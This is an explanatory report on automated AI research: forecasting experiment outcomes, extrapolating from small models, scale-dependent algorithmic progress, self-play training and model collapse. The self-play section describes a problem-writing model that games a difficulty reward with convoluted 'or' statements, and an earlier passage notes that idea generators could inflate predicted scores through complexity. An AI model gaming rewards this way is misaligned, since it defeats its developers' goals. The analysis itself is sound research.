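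The system probably relies partly on shortcuts, such as features that published winners tend to share, but not on them alone. One possible shortcut is to choose the newer idea, because a paper's new method usually beats the older methods in the same paper. But the system did about equally well whether the newer or the older idea had won, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas barely affected its predictions. Wen and colleagues then had a language model propose hundreds of other possible shortcuts, and kept 289 that they could test. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the shortcut pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it did not.

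The most realistic test compared each of 33 unpublished ideas with an existing method. Researchers had spent about 103 hours per idea carrying them out. The system was right on 21 of the 33 (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the skill extends to unpublished ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) later found that small fine-tuned models could match or beat leading ones at a similar task, but it did not establish how much they help in choosing which ideas to pursue.

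### Research agents that predict before they run

In 2026 several groups built prediction into agents that write and run machine learning programs. These agents can write a program in minutes, but training the model it specifies may take hours. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, collected 18,438 pairs of programs and asked two language models which program in each pair would score higher. The better model was right 61.5% of the time, compared with 50.8% for a rule that always chose the more complex program. Accuracy fell to 31.1% when the task was to pick the best program from a longer list. Even so, an agent that used the predictions to decide what to run reached good solutions six times faster.

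In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) measured how much small test runs improve accuracy. Three leading models judged 65% to 67% of 1,000 pairs of programs correctly from reading alone. When an agent could first spend five minutes running cut-down versions of the programs, accuracy rose to 78.5%, and with four hours it reached 84%.

They also tried both methods in complete research runs on 20 tasks. With either method, the agent took about 15 hours to reach the score that the unguided agent reached in 24. Its final score rose from 0.684 to 0.711 with predictions alone and to 0.729 with five-minute test runs. An idealised agent that ran every candidate, with the extra time not counted, scored 0.748. Prediction by reading therefore gave about 40% of the improvement from running every candidate, and the short test runs raised this to about 70%.

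Language models predict the effect of a change better when they can consult records of earlier experiments. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gathered the results of 2,653 changes to how models are trained or run. They asked language models to predict the effects of changes whose results the models had not seen, and scored the predicted rankings by their rank correlation with the real ones, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Records from the same set-up raised the average correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. Records from other set-ups also helped, though less. In one set-up they compared 13 language models, and the weakest model with records ranked the changes better than the strongest model without them. An AI company with a large archive of failed and successful experiments may therefore have an advantage that competitors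 could not match with a more capable model alone. Building such an archive takes a lot of computing, however. These records took about 172,000 GPU-hours to produce, or nearly 20 years on a single chip.

*MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model on about 500,000 earlier runs to predict everything a program would print, including error messages and the final score. On new programs for familiar tasks, its prediction matched the real output 77.9% of the time. It predicted every syntax error, which is visible in the code, but was worst at predicting timeouts. One agent used the model's predictions and ran a program for real when the model's confidence was low. It spent 30–40% less time on real runs than an agent that ran every program it selected, and its results were broadly similar.

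### Screening a thousand changes

These savings are large, but they come from choosing which changes to test. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidate changes are real improvements, and that a predictor is right 80% of the time about good and bad changes alike. It flags 8 of the 10 improvements, but also wrongly flags 198 (20%) of the other 990 changes. The developer then runs 206 tests instead of 1,000 and misses two improvements.

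However, only about 4% of the flagged changes are real improvements. If the developer adopted all 206 without testing them, the recipe would gain 8 good changes and 198 useless or harmful ones. For even half of the flagged changes to be real improvements, the predictor would have to reject more than 99% of the bad changes. But in the tests described above, one of the two candidates is always better, so random guessing is right half the time. A predictor can therefore score well on pairs and still produce many false alarms when good ideas are rare.

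A second predictor could check the first one's list, but this helps much less if both make the same mistakes. A majority vote among the three models in Foster and colleagues' study would have been right about 73% of the time if their errors had been independent. It was right 68% of the time, barely better than the best single model, probably because leading language models learn from much of the same text. A real test run adds information that none of the models had.

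### When a search optimises against the predictor

The example assumes that the predictor stays 80% accurate however the developer uses it. In practice, its errors are larger among changes selected for their high predicted scores, because a change can rank highly by being good or by being overrated. If ten changes all have no effect, and the predictor's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the top-ranked change will appear to gain about 1.5 points on average. With 1,000 such changes, the top-ranked one will appear to gain about 3.2 points, although it still has no effect.

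A search that adjusts its proposals in response to the predictor can do worse. Wen and colleagues found that their system leaned slightly towards complex and specialised ideas, and they suggest using its predictions as a reward for training models that generate ideas. A model trained on that reward alone could raise its score by making its ideas more complex, whether or not they worked better. *Design-Bench* (2022), a set of test problems for design by computer, describes how optimising a design against a learned score tends to produce unfamiliar designs that "fool" the predictor into giving a high value.

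Predictions can also be wrong for unfamiliar designs when nothing is exploiting the predictor. Ko and colleagues' model matched the real output 77.9% of the time on tasks it had trained on, but only 53.3% of the time on three tasks left out of its training. Staying close to familiar designs would keep the predictions reliable, but the best designs usually lie at the edge of the existing data or beyond it. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) identifies this as the main difficulty of optimising from a fixed set of past results. The difficulty is especially relevant to recursive self-improvement, which needs changes nobody has tried.

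Each adopted improvement can also make old records misleading, because it moves the recipe further from the conditions of earlier experiments. Wang and colleagues give an example involving Muon, a method for adjusting parameters during training. Changes similar to one variant of Muon had helped in most of the records from other set-ups, so a simple statistical predictor estimated that the variant would reduce the error of a small model called Nanochat by 0.018. But Nanochat's recipe already included Muon, and the variant increased the error by 0.036. A language model that had information about the recipe predicted this increase almost exactly without any records, which suggests that understanding the recipe can sometimes make up for missing data.

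Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, measured what happens when predictions replace real results during training. They trained research agents by rewarding programs that scored well, and wrote the predicted score as

predicted score = true score + bias + noise

The noise averages out to zero, but the bias does not. Under standard assumptions, they proved a guarantee on the agent's final performance. It contains an error term proportional to the square of the largest bias, and further training does not remove that term. In the experiments, a small agent trained on real runs reached an average percentile of 15.2 on the leaderboards of machine learning competitions. One trained only on predictions reached 12.9 with less than a third of the compute.

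Yang and colleagues then used real runs for about 10% of the training. Mixing real and predicted scores without correction gave 13.5, still below training on real runs alone. When they used the real runs to correct the bias in the predictions, and gave real scores more weight than noisy predicted ones, the agent reached 16.4 with about a third of the compute. A small share of real results can be enough if it is used to keep correcting the predictor. As a similar safeguard, Ko and colleagues' agent always runs programs whose predicted scores would set a new record, because overrated programs are most likely to turn up among these.

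Most of the real runs that these predictors learned from were small. The networks in Wang and colleagues' experiments on the text-prediction stage of training had between 100 and 190 million parameters, while the largest models have many billions. A predictor trained on small runs can at best forecast the result of another small experiment, and the developer still has to find out whether that result holds at full scale.

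## What experiments on small models show about large ones

Developers test ideas on small models because large ones cost too much to train twice. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the compute for a run grows with the square of the model's size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that one run of a model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million parameters, or 65,536 runs at 4 million. A developer could therefore test tens of thousands of ideas on the smallest model with the compute needed to test one on the largest, but this helps only if the idea that performs best at 4 million parameters also performs best at full size.

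### Scaling laws and crossing curves

A model's loss is its average error in predicting text, so a lower loss is better. Over large ranges of compute, loss tends to follow a curve called a scaling law. In the notation of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), slightly adapted, it is

L(C) = L∞ + b × C^(−α)

where C is training compute, L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, b sets the height of the curve and α sets how fast it falls. On logarithmic axes, the excess loss (the part above the floor) is a straight line with slope −α. Researchers can therefore train a few small models, draw a line through the results and extend it to the size they care about. The slope is usually shallow. If α is 0.1, ten times as much compute removes only about a fifth of the excess loss.

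Excess loss can fall at different rates for two designs as compute grows. Suppose design X has an excess loss of 1.00 with one unit of compute, and this falls by 20% with each tenfold increase in compute. Design Y starts at 1.10, but its excess loss falls by 25% each time.

| Compute spent on each design | Excess loss of X | Excess loss of Y | Compute Y needs to match X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 2.1 |
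| 100 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 76 |
| 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 2,700 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 97,000 |

The curves cross at about 30 units. A researcher who tests both designs at 1 unit and at 10 will find X better both times and may discard Y, a scale-dependent improvement that needs only a tenth of the compute at a million units. Y's disadvantage shrinks from 0.10 to 0.025 between the two tests, which is a warning, but random variation between runs can easily hide a difference that small.

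Extrapolating from small models has misled developers before. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times, a result now known as Chinchilla after their model. Later researchers traced the disagreement to details that matter most in small models, such as which parameters to count. In the meantime, as Lourie and colleagues recount, developers trained early language models on too little text.

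### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Training a model requires choosing settings, or hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each parameter moves at each step. A bad learning rate can make a good idea look useless, and the best rate for a small model is usually wrong for a large one. Each unit in a wider network adds up more inputs, so moving every parameter by the same amount changes the total by more.

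In 2021, Greg Yang and colleagues proposed rescaling the network so that the best settings stay the same at every width. For most layers, under the usual training method, this means making the learning rate inversely proportional to the width and adjusting the parameters' starting values to match. If the best rate at width 256 is 0.008, the rule gives 0.00025 at width 8,192 without a search on the large model. *σTransfer* (2026) extends the method to a setting used in estimating a model's uncertainty. Under the standard set-up, the best value of that setting kept drifting by a factor of about 1.6 with each doubling of width, so it could not be reliably chosen using a small model. With the rescaling, the best value converged as width increased.

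Settings also carry over because large models are less sensitive to them. When Lourie and colleagues tried random settings, the share that came close to the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. This makes small models harder to test fairly. Trying 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size gave no reliable scaling law, and it took 256 to get an accurate one. Many researchers who found small experiments untrustworthy had probably not tuned them enough. Automated research could fix this, since trying 256 combinations on a tiny model takes little compute and software can do the tedious work.

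Lourie and colleagues then applied the method to an old dispute over whether a network's normalisation layers, which keep its internal numbers at a steady size, should come before or after each main calculation. Researchers had taken nearly three years to settle on "before". The team reached the same answer with about 1,500 small runs, which together used about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs. The extrapolated curves alone were not enough to decide, because the result depended on whether the two designs had the same floor. If they did, "before" stayed ahead, but if each had its own, "after" seemed to win at sizes beyond any the team tested. They preferred "before" because it did better at the sizes they had tested and was easier to tune. That seems sensible, but they already knew the right answer, and an automated researcher testing a new idea would not.

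### How often small runs pick the winner

Researchers can measure how often small runs identify the better option only if they also train the rejected options at full size. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this for training data in *DataDecide*. They prepared 25 data recipes with different sources, text filtering and methods of removing duplicates. They trained models of 14 sizes on each recipe, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random starting points for each size, or 1,050 models in total. For each of the 300 pairs of recipes, they then checked whether the recipe that won at a small size also won at 1 billion parameters, judged by the average score on ten multiple-choice tests.

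Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the better of two recipes about 80% of the time, using roughly 2% of the compute of a full-size run. About 60 of the 300 pairs were therefore ranked wrongly. Some of these errors occurred because the recipe that was better at small scale was worse at large scale. Others came from noise, since the scores of billion-parameter models trained on the same recipe could vary with a standard deviation of up to two percentage points. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a scaling law to several model sizes. None chose recipes more accurately than ranking them at a single size with the same compute, even though a scaling law should in principle make it possible to predict when a ranking will reverse.

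Very small models often do no better than guessing on hard tests, and their scores then don't show which data is better. Magnusson and colleagues instead recorded the probability that each model gave to the correct answer. This raised the share of correct choices of data from about chance to 80% on two coding tests, but did not help on two mathematics tests.

*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports less encouraging results for common practice, based on more than 20,000 training runs. At standard learning rates, the rankings of data recipes on small and large models had a correlation below 0.75, and choosing a recipe based on the small models could raise the large model's loss by more than 0.25. The small models were better guides when trained at much lower learning rates. Neither study tested models of the size that matters most here, because a leading AI company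 would treat a billion-parameter model as a small experiment.

Recent work on architectures has measured how well small runs predict the loss of larger models, rather than how often they identify the better design. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) fitted scaling laws to two designs, Qwen3.5 and OLMo3, using runs of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. It then tested the predictions on two larger models of each design, trained with up to about ten times the largest of those budgets, and all the predicted losses were within 0.5% of the real ones. This is impressive, but it may not be accurate enough to choose between two close designs. The predictions were slightly too high for Qwen3.5 and slightly too low for OLMo3, so a comparison based on them could have been biased towards OLMo3 by up to 0.8%. The predictions were less accurate for a Qwen3.5 model trained on about 13 times as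 much text per parameter as the comparable small runs. The error was 1.5%, and the learning rate finally chosen was 3.6 times the predicted best.

### How much past progress depended on scale

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the algorithmic efficiency of language models rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looked for the innovations behind the estimated increase.

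One study began with ablations, removing one improvement at a time from a modern model with 3.6 million parameters and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. The compute needed was lower by a factor of 1.17 with a newer activation function (the simple operation applied to each unit's output), 1.44 with a better way of encoding word order, and 1.87 with the normalisation layers placed before each main calculation instead of after it. Different schedules for lowering the learning rate during training made a difference of less than 5%.

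The combined gain was also smaller than the separate gains implied. Multiplying the separate gains made the modern model 21.7 times as efficient as the best kind of design from before 2017, but the measured figure was 7.9. Published estimates for improvements that the experiments could not test well, including better data, brought the total to about 76, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

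Individual gains of this size are hard to confirm by extrapolation. With the floor and slope that Gundlach and colleagues use, a 0.5% error in a predicted loss of 2.5 equals the effect of about 25% more compute, which is more than the benefit of the newer activation function.

Most of the missing factor seems to come from scale. Before 2017, the leading language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one piece at a time and carry a running memory. Transformers, the design behind current models, can look back at all the earlier text directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and found a slope (α) of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers. At 10¹⁶ operations the Transformer was about seven times as efficient, and each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles that advantage. Extended to lower compute, the two lines cross at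 around 10¹³ operations, so a researcher working below that scale might have rejected the Transformer, the most important innovation of the period.

Extended upwards to the compute of 2023, about 10²² operations, the lines imply a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with early Transformers. The switch to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and text adds a factor of 3.7, and everything else that they count adds 2.6. The total is about 3,360, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. (An earlier version, which MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* summarises, extended the lines to 2025 and put the share at 91%.)

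The rate of progress therefore depends on the size of the model. Efficiency rose about 2.1-fold a year at the frontier, but it may have risen only about 1.3-fold a year, or 20-fold over the whole period, for models trained with a constant 10¹⁶ operations. Cunningham and colleagues attribute somewhat higher rates to the same study, 2.5-fold at frontier scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, uses the earlier version's figures to calculate that efficiency doubled every 7 months with growing compute, but every 13 months at a fixed 10¹⁸ operations. Even the slower rate is almost entirely due to the Transformer.

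Measured efficiency can therefore rise without anyone having a new idea. If a company trains the same kind of modern Transformer with more compute every year, its efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but doesn't grow relative to a slightly simpler Transformer.

The exact figures are sensitive to the slopes, because the lines extend far beyond the experiments. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, though the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it. They also tried only eight learning rates at each size, far fewer than the 256 combinations that Lourie and colleagues needed, and they acknowledge that better settings might improve the LSTM's slope. However, they may have understated the role of scale. They counted mixture-of-experts, a design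 that uses only part of the network for each piece of text, as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites two studies in which its advantage grows with compute, to sevenfold at 10²² operations in one and twentyfold at 10²⁰ in the other.

### When better algorithms stop helping

If most gains in efficiency need more compute to take effect, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might run out of ways to improve their models. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of this in a short formula. The usual assumption is that capability equals A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. They consider instead

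capability = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is whichever of the two is smaller.

Suppose that T is 100. With A at 50, capability is 50 × 100 = 5,000, and doubling A to 100 doubles capability to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 has no effect, because T is now the smaller number and capability stays at 100 × 100. If the developer then doubles T to 200, capability rises fourfold, to 200 × 200 = 40,000, because the extra compute also allows better use of the existing algorithms. If capability worked this way, a company that automated all its research without buying more chips would improve its models until A reached T, after which better algorithms would not make them any more capable.

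In the formula, once A exceeds T, ten times as much compute makes the available algorithms ten times as useful. The evidence supports a much weaker effect, since the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM only about doubles with the same increase. Efficiency also rose at fixed compute, though slowly.

Cunningham and colleagues also reply that researchers may have found large-scale methods because compute was growing. Developers expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for methods that would work better with more of it. They had no reason to look for methods that needed far more compute than anyone had, and no way to test them. If compute were fixed, human or AI researchers would have a reason to look for methods that get more out of the runs they can do, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

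This is plausible, but the record of those laboratories supports it only modestly. Many academic researchers had small budgets throughout the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied, so they had good reason to find methods that work at small scale. The gains they could use still came to less than 100-fold in eleven years. A much larger workforce of AI researchers might do better if it had enough compute for its experiments.

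A company that stopped adding chips today would also stop at a far larger scale than 10¹⁶ operations. Forethought suggests that each increase in compute opens up methods that did not work, or did not visibly work, at smaller scales. Researchers have had little time to explore the methods available at the newest scale, so past progress at a fixed small scale may be a poor guide to what they would find. Forethought therefore thinks that scale dependence could count either for or against an intelligence explosion.

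Small experiments are an unreliable way to search for algorithms that improve large models. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some algorithms might make small models worse and large ones better, and a search that keeps only the winners of small tests would discard them. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described the opposite problem, in which many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Developers can catch these failures by repeating the test with more compute, but they would not retest an idea they had already rejected.

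### Better data as a rival explanation

In the February 2026 essay "The least understood driver of AI progress", Ho, of Epoch AI, gives a best guess that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. A tenfold rate would mean a millionfold gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds this hard to explain by algorithms alone, because the two models are not so different in design.

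Ho thinks scale dependence explains part of the gain and better data explains much of the rest. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text and to text that other models generate for training. They also train small models to imitate large ones. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of the model it imitated with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. Ho also notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

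Ho finds the work of Gundlach and colleagues interesting but is cautious about it, because it is a single study that extrapolates over about five orders of magnitude and includes no experiments on data or the later stages of training. Even so, it led Ho to consider an intelligence explosion less likely on balance than before, though still possible. A tenfold yearly gain is much faster than earlier analyses assumed, which suggests that research effort produces more progress than previously thought. But some of the gain came from adding training compute, and AIs doing research with a fixed supply of chips could not repeat that part. Ho gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in one year once AI does the research.

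If better data is the main cause of progress, the limit on training compute matters less, since AI systems might write better practice problems for their successors without larger training runs. But the benefit of a data improvement can also depend on scale. Forethought cites a paper in which filtering the training text helped when compute was scarce, but not filtering worked best when there was enough compute.

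## Learning from self-made problems and data

If better data explains much of AI's past progress, a system that produces its own data might keep improving without new text from people. A developer can have a model set itself problems, attempt them, and learn from the attempts that succeed. The model's success rate also shows whether it is getting better.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to look ahead through the most promising continuations, which usually leads to a better move than the network's first guess. When the game ends, the rules determine who won. Training then brings the network's first guesses closer to the moves found by looking ahead,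 and its estimates closer to the actual results. The next game starts with a better network, so looking ahead works better too.

AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of training, according to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, from the news site Transformer. It learned by playing against itself, which suits chess because the opponent is always as strong as the player and the rules determine the result. A language model has no such opponent, so it needs another source of problems at the right level and a way to check its answers.

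### Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had one language model both write problems and solve them. Each problem consists of a short Python program, an input and the resulting output. The model proposes a program and an input, and the computer runs the program twice, rejecting it if it crashes or gives two different outputs. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs, and Python checks its answer.

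The model earns a reward for each correct answer, and also for proposing useful problems. If it solves a proposed problem in a share s of its attempts, the proposal earns

reward = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

A proposed problem that the model solves in two of eight attempts earns a reward of 0.75, and one it solves in six of eight earns 0.25. Problems that it always or never solves earn no reward, because the model has little to learn from them. Training makes rewarded proposals and answers more likely, and the cycle repeats.

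Training on self-made problems raised the average score of a coding model with 7 billion parameters from 40.2 to 50.4 on coding and mathematics tests. The best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected scored 48.6. The mathematics average rose by 15.2 points, although the model practised only on programs. Larger models gained more, with the average score rising 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

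The "zero" in the name refers only to practice problems. Zhao and colleagues supplied a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged, but the model had already learned from a vast amount of human text. The gains may also depend on the model. The models above all belong to the Qwen family, and a Llama model gained only 3.2 points. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe an experiment in which a related Qwen model gained 21.4 points on a mathematics test from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. One explanation is that the model had seen the test problems before. Some of the apparent gains from practice may therefore come from knowledge the model already had.

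### Why self-play stalls

Later systems extended the method to other tasks, including using software tools, but many stopped improving early. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) describes systems that improve rapidly at first but collapse after a few rounds, as the problems they propose become trivial or unsolvable.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, found a less obvious failure in longer runs. They gave a model 3,323 theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof. For each theorem still unproved, a second copy of the model wrote an easier, related problem for practice. When this second copy was rewarded only for difficulty, it learned to write long, convoluted statements. More than 80% of them had conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or",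 compared with under 10% of the original theorems. The first copy could prove many of these statements, but the practice helped it little with the original theorems.

Bailey and colleagues added a third copy, the Guide, which scored each practice problem for relevance and clarity. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the theorems than a related model with 671 billion parameters. However, the small model had made 6.3 million attempts in training, while the large one had only four tries at each theorem.

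Most of the benefit came from basing the practice problems on unproved theorems. With neither these targets nor the Guide, self-play did no better than ordinary training on the theorems. With the targets alone, the estimated long-run success rate was 65.5%. Adding the Guide raised it to 67.1%, a small difference given that the estimates varied by about one percentage point. The targets came from mathematics problems that people had written, so people were still deciding what the system should learn.

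*CompassPlay* (2026) also relies on outside problems. It rewards a proposed problem if training on that problem would change the model's parameters in a similar direction to training on a fixed set of solved problems.

A simpler precaution is to stop training the copy that writes the problems, as in AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover. Bailey and colleagues found that this worked better than ordinary training but worse than their full method, because the solver soon learned to solve every problem the unchanging copy could write. They didn't train their Guide either, but they expect the hardest problems would require it.

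### Can a closed system gain information?

A common objection to self-play is that a model's outputs come only from its parameters and some random numbers, so training on them can't add anything new. Information theory supports this in one sense, since processing data cannot increase the information it contains about its source. For example, a model with no access to outside data cannot learn last night's football results by practising.

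But this sense of information leaves out the work needed to reach a conclusion. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, yet nobody knows what most of those moves are. AlphaZero's training added no facts about chess that the rules didn't already imply, but it made some of those facts usable in play.

Suppose a model solves a certain problem once in 1,000 attempts. A developer who runs 10,000 attempts and has an exact checker will find about ten correct solutions. Training the model on these can make it solve the problem reliably. The new information comes from the checker, because picking out one attempt in 1,000 takes about ten bits (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10).

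The method needs an occasional success. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that if the probability of a correct answer starts at exactly zero, this kind of training keeps it there. Easier practice problems may get around this. Bailey and colleagues' system proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary training never solved, though it made about twice as many attempts.

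### When the checker makes mistakes

Now suppose the checker wrongly passes 1% of failures. If one of 1,000 attempts is correct, about ten of the other 999 also pass, so a developer who trains on everything that passes trains mostly on wrong answers.

The kind of mistake determines whether this ruins the training. Suppose the mistakes are random, so that correct answers always pass and wrong ones pass one time in 100, and that after each round the model reproduces the mixture of answers that passed. The ratio of right to wrong answers then grows a hundredfold each round, from about 1:1,000 to 1:10, then 10:1, then 1,000:1. After three rounds the model is right 99.9% of the time.

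But suppose the 1% are all the same kind of wrong answer, and the checker passes that kind every time. The first round still gives ten wrong answers for every correct one. From then on both kinds always pass, so the ratio stays at 10:1 however long training continues.

Rad and colleagues give a general condition for random errors, based on

J = (share of correct answers that pass) − (share of wrong answers that pass)

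In their theory, the model improves whenever J is above zero, though more slowly when J is small, and gets worse when J is below zero. In the example, J is 0.99. Their experiments on writing Python programs also showed the switch between improving and getting worse at zero.

Gupta and Joshi's survey supports the distinction between random and predictable errors. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. However, a Llama model collapsed when they reversed 30%. In another study, the checker wrongly passed answers containing the word "python", and accuracy was only 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. Ordinary flaws in code tests may be less dangerous than that checker's error. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that the share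 of false passes did not grow during training, even though nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs.

Bad data can do more harm in self-play, because bad problems also influence which problems the model proposes next. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the outputs of programs it had written itself. With a strict filter that admitted only programs with a consistent output, accuracy rose from 14% to 67%, even though the model was rewarded only for agreement among its own answers. Final accuracy was still 65.1% when the filter let through 20% of the invalid programs, but only 0.4% when it let through 40%. At 40%, the filter's J was still 0.6, so Rad and colleagues' condition would not have predicted the collapse. Even with the strict filter, learning stalled late in training, when fewer than 1% of the proposed programs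 were usable.

The closed-system objection is closest to the truth when nothing outside the model checks its work. Gupta and Joshi report that training on a model's own majority answers can help on small sets of problems, but that this and similar methods eventually collapse on large ones. In one run, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward itself kept rising. In one study, supplying correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse, provided that researchers chose those problems carefully. The outside check can also be software, such as a Python interpreter or proof checker.

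### Model collapse

Models can also learn from their own text without a checker. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated this. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. When they kept a random 10% of the original text, performance got only slightly worse.

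When models learn from text written by earlier models, rare facts disappear first. Suppose a fact appears in one document in 10,000, and each generation of models writes 10,000 documents. Even a model that has learned the correct frequency has about a 37% chance of leaving the fact out of all 10,000, and later models that learn only from those documents cannot recover it. This loss of rare cases over generations is called model collapse.

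Developers rarely throw away their old data, however. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained series of small language models on children's stories. The error rose when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to the old. Keeping good original data helped here even though larger language models had written it. In image models, adding new data to the old only slowed the decline.

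They also proved that, for simple linear models, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations when new data replaces the old. When data accumulates instead, the i-th generation adds only 1/i² as much error as the first, so the total added error never exceeds about 1.64 times what the first generation added.

Researchers still disagree about how much real data is enough. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that replacing all real data with synthetic data leads to collapse in a simple statistical model, and finds that even 1% real data changes the outcome. But *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. The two results are compatible, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports a dispute over whether accumulating data prevents collapse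 or only delays it. If it only delays collapse, each generation may need fresh real data.

Recursive self-improvement requires each successor to be better than the last, not just to avoid collapse. Selecting which generated samples to train on could provide that improvement. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) lists verifying generated samples and keeping real data among the main remedies for collapse. Most of the collapse experiments trained on everything the models wrote, so they are weak evidence against a system that filters its training data with a good checker.

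### Narrow and broad capabilities

Self-made practice should therefore work first in games, programming and mathematics, where software can check answers with little compute and checking is often much easier than finding the answer. No comparable checker exists for a legal strategy or the importance of a research question. Even in mathematics, Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement but not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

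The same applies within AI research. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with work that is cheap to verify, such as making finished models run more efficiently, than with designing new architectures, which requires expensive tests. They distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which produce value in the wider economy. Only the narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so progress in algorithms could accelerate while AI improves much more slowly at, say, running a hospital. Broad capabilities would accelerate too only if better algorithms kept improving them, which a shortage of data about the relevant tasks could prevent.

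Cunningham and colleagues call this clean division a strong simplification. A narrow acceleration might include much of mathematics and programming, and it could eventually spread to work that is harder to check. Absolute Zero improved at mathematics by practicing on programs, which shows that skills can spread from one field to another, but software can check the answers in both of those fields.

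### Will data run out?

AI research may depend on skills that nobody has recorded. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), told Transformer that these include judging which experiments are worthwhile, coordinating many projects and running enormous computing clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has done yet. Reed expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, collecting enough data to begin would take months and the first attempt to use it would fail.

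Peter McIntyre runs a company that builds training environments (simulated tasks with built-in rewards) for AI developers. He says the work depends on scarce human experts and that rushing it produces "slop". He knows the business well, but he also has a commercial interest in human expertise remaining necessary.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, expects AI systems to overcome the shortage by learning more from less data. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, far less than Waymo's self-driving cars needed, so it must be possible to learn much more efficiently. This seems right, but the teenager has also spent many years learning how objects and people move. Davidson also expects the market to solve the shortage, and AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most past progress in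 algorithms was "data-augmenting", in which case data would not become a bottleneck.

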